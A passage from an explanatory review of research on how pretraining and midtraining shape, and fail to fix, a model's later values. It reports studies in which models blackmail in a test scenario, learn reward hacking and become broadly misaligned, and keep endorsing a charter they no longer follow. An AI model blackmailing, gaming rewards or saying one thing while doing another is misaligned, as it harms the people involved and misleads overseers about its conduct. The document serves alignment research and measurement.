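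Anthropic had more lasting results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about the company's written principles and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In a test where a model can blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The documents, models and later training all differed from OpenAI's, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrast.

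Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later fine-tuning can adopt different values if their midtraining documents differ. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how robust this effect is. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, and the midtraining documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of fair rules or minimized cost. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-weight model followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after midtraining on the cost documents.

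This is strong path dependence, but 164 fine-tuning examples that favoured profit over the charter, 2% of the total, were enough to overturn it. They cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%, although its midtraining had used 190 million tokens. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, without written-out reasoning, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Most of these results come from one seed per setting.

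*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar split between what models said and how they behaved. The researchers added documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. They hoped that a model that later learned to reward hack would not become harmful in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to do it. The method could steer later learning when it added new associations, but its effects were unpredictable when it had to override existing ones.

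Internal features can last longer than the behaviour they support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined directions corresponding to character traits in the internal signals of a 7-billion-weight model. Directions found early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken those traits after post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. But the experiment shows that the directions remain usable, not how strongly the finished model will express each trait.

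### Whether longer pretraining makes tuning harder

If early traits harden as training goes on, models pretrained for longer should be more difficult to change. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a reasoning test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

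They propose that the cause is fragility rather than resistance to change. In smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions worsened after either this noise or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Smaller updates reduce the damage but can limit what the model learns from fine-tuning.

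The decline did not appear in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in the smaller model began at roughly 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it. The study also measured general ability, so its results don't show whether values or goals become harder to change.

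### Equal accuracy with different behaviour

Strong regularization can make test accuracy almost independent of the starting weights. It is tempting to infer that the finished models also behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, but a model with two weights is enough to show that this doesn't follow. Let

output = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂

and suppose that in all the training and test data the two inputs are equal, and the label equals both of them. Any weights with u₁² + u₂² = 1 are then perfect on both sets. Each step of SGD with weight decay multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. With very weak weight decay, training leads to:

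| Starting weights | Final u₁², u₂² | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (20, 10) | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 2) | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Training has erased the initial weight size, and test accuracy doesn't depend on the initial weights, but the answer to the unfamiliar input (1, 0) still depends on which weight was larger initially. Longer training, stronger weight decay or noise in the labels wouldn't remove this dependence, because they also multiply both weights by the same factor. A single training example with unequal inputs would break this symmetry, much as a few conflicting examples changed the ship dispatchers.

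The size of the gap in real networks depends on the task. The accuracy of Jordan's ImageNet networks varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even on sketches. The ship-dispatcher models had one of two midtraining histories and were then fine-tuned on examples that could not distinguish the motives. Afterward, the two groups differed by at least 82 percentage points in how often they followed the charter. In some image experiments, a full training recipe removed the harm from random-label starts, but these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test photographs and did not test whether the networks would also agree on unfamiliar ones.

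### What a developer could measure

The most direct way to check whether the starting point matters is to run the same later training from several starting points and compare the models' behaviour on inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. The comparison needs to include individual answers, because a set of models split between two opposite behaviours can have the same average score as a set of identical models. For a language model, repeating only post-training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it can't reveal variation that arises in pretraining.

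Rare outcomes need many runs. If none of n independent runs shows a certain behaviour, its true frequency could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is about 26% for ten runs and 3% for a hundred. It also covers only the kind of variation that the runs include, so runs that differ only in seed can't rule out the effect of a different midtraining stage.

Early tests are reliable only if scores at intermediate checkpoints predict final ones. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model trained to adopt a desired character scored 52.1% on a test of its principles at the end of pretraining, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training, so a test at an earlier checkpoint can mislead. A better early test would give each checkpoint a short, standard round of post-training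 before measuring it.

The relationship can also vary by subject. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) tested whether pretraining mixtures that made a model's confidence match its performance still did so after fine-tuning. Across nine mixtures, the correlation between the two stages in a 240-million-weight model was 0.73 for commonsense questions and −0.41 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the negative correlation may be chance.

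A developer could test how firmly an early trait is fixed by adding small amounts of conflicting training data later and recording how much it takes to change the model's choices. The test has to involve actions, because the dispatcher model still endorsed its charter in conversation after it had stopped following it. For cases where two motives produce the same actions, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what a model believes. Copies of the model are taught opposite beliefs about which action earns reward. If they then act differently, the prospect of reward is probably influencing their actions.
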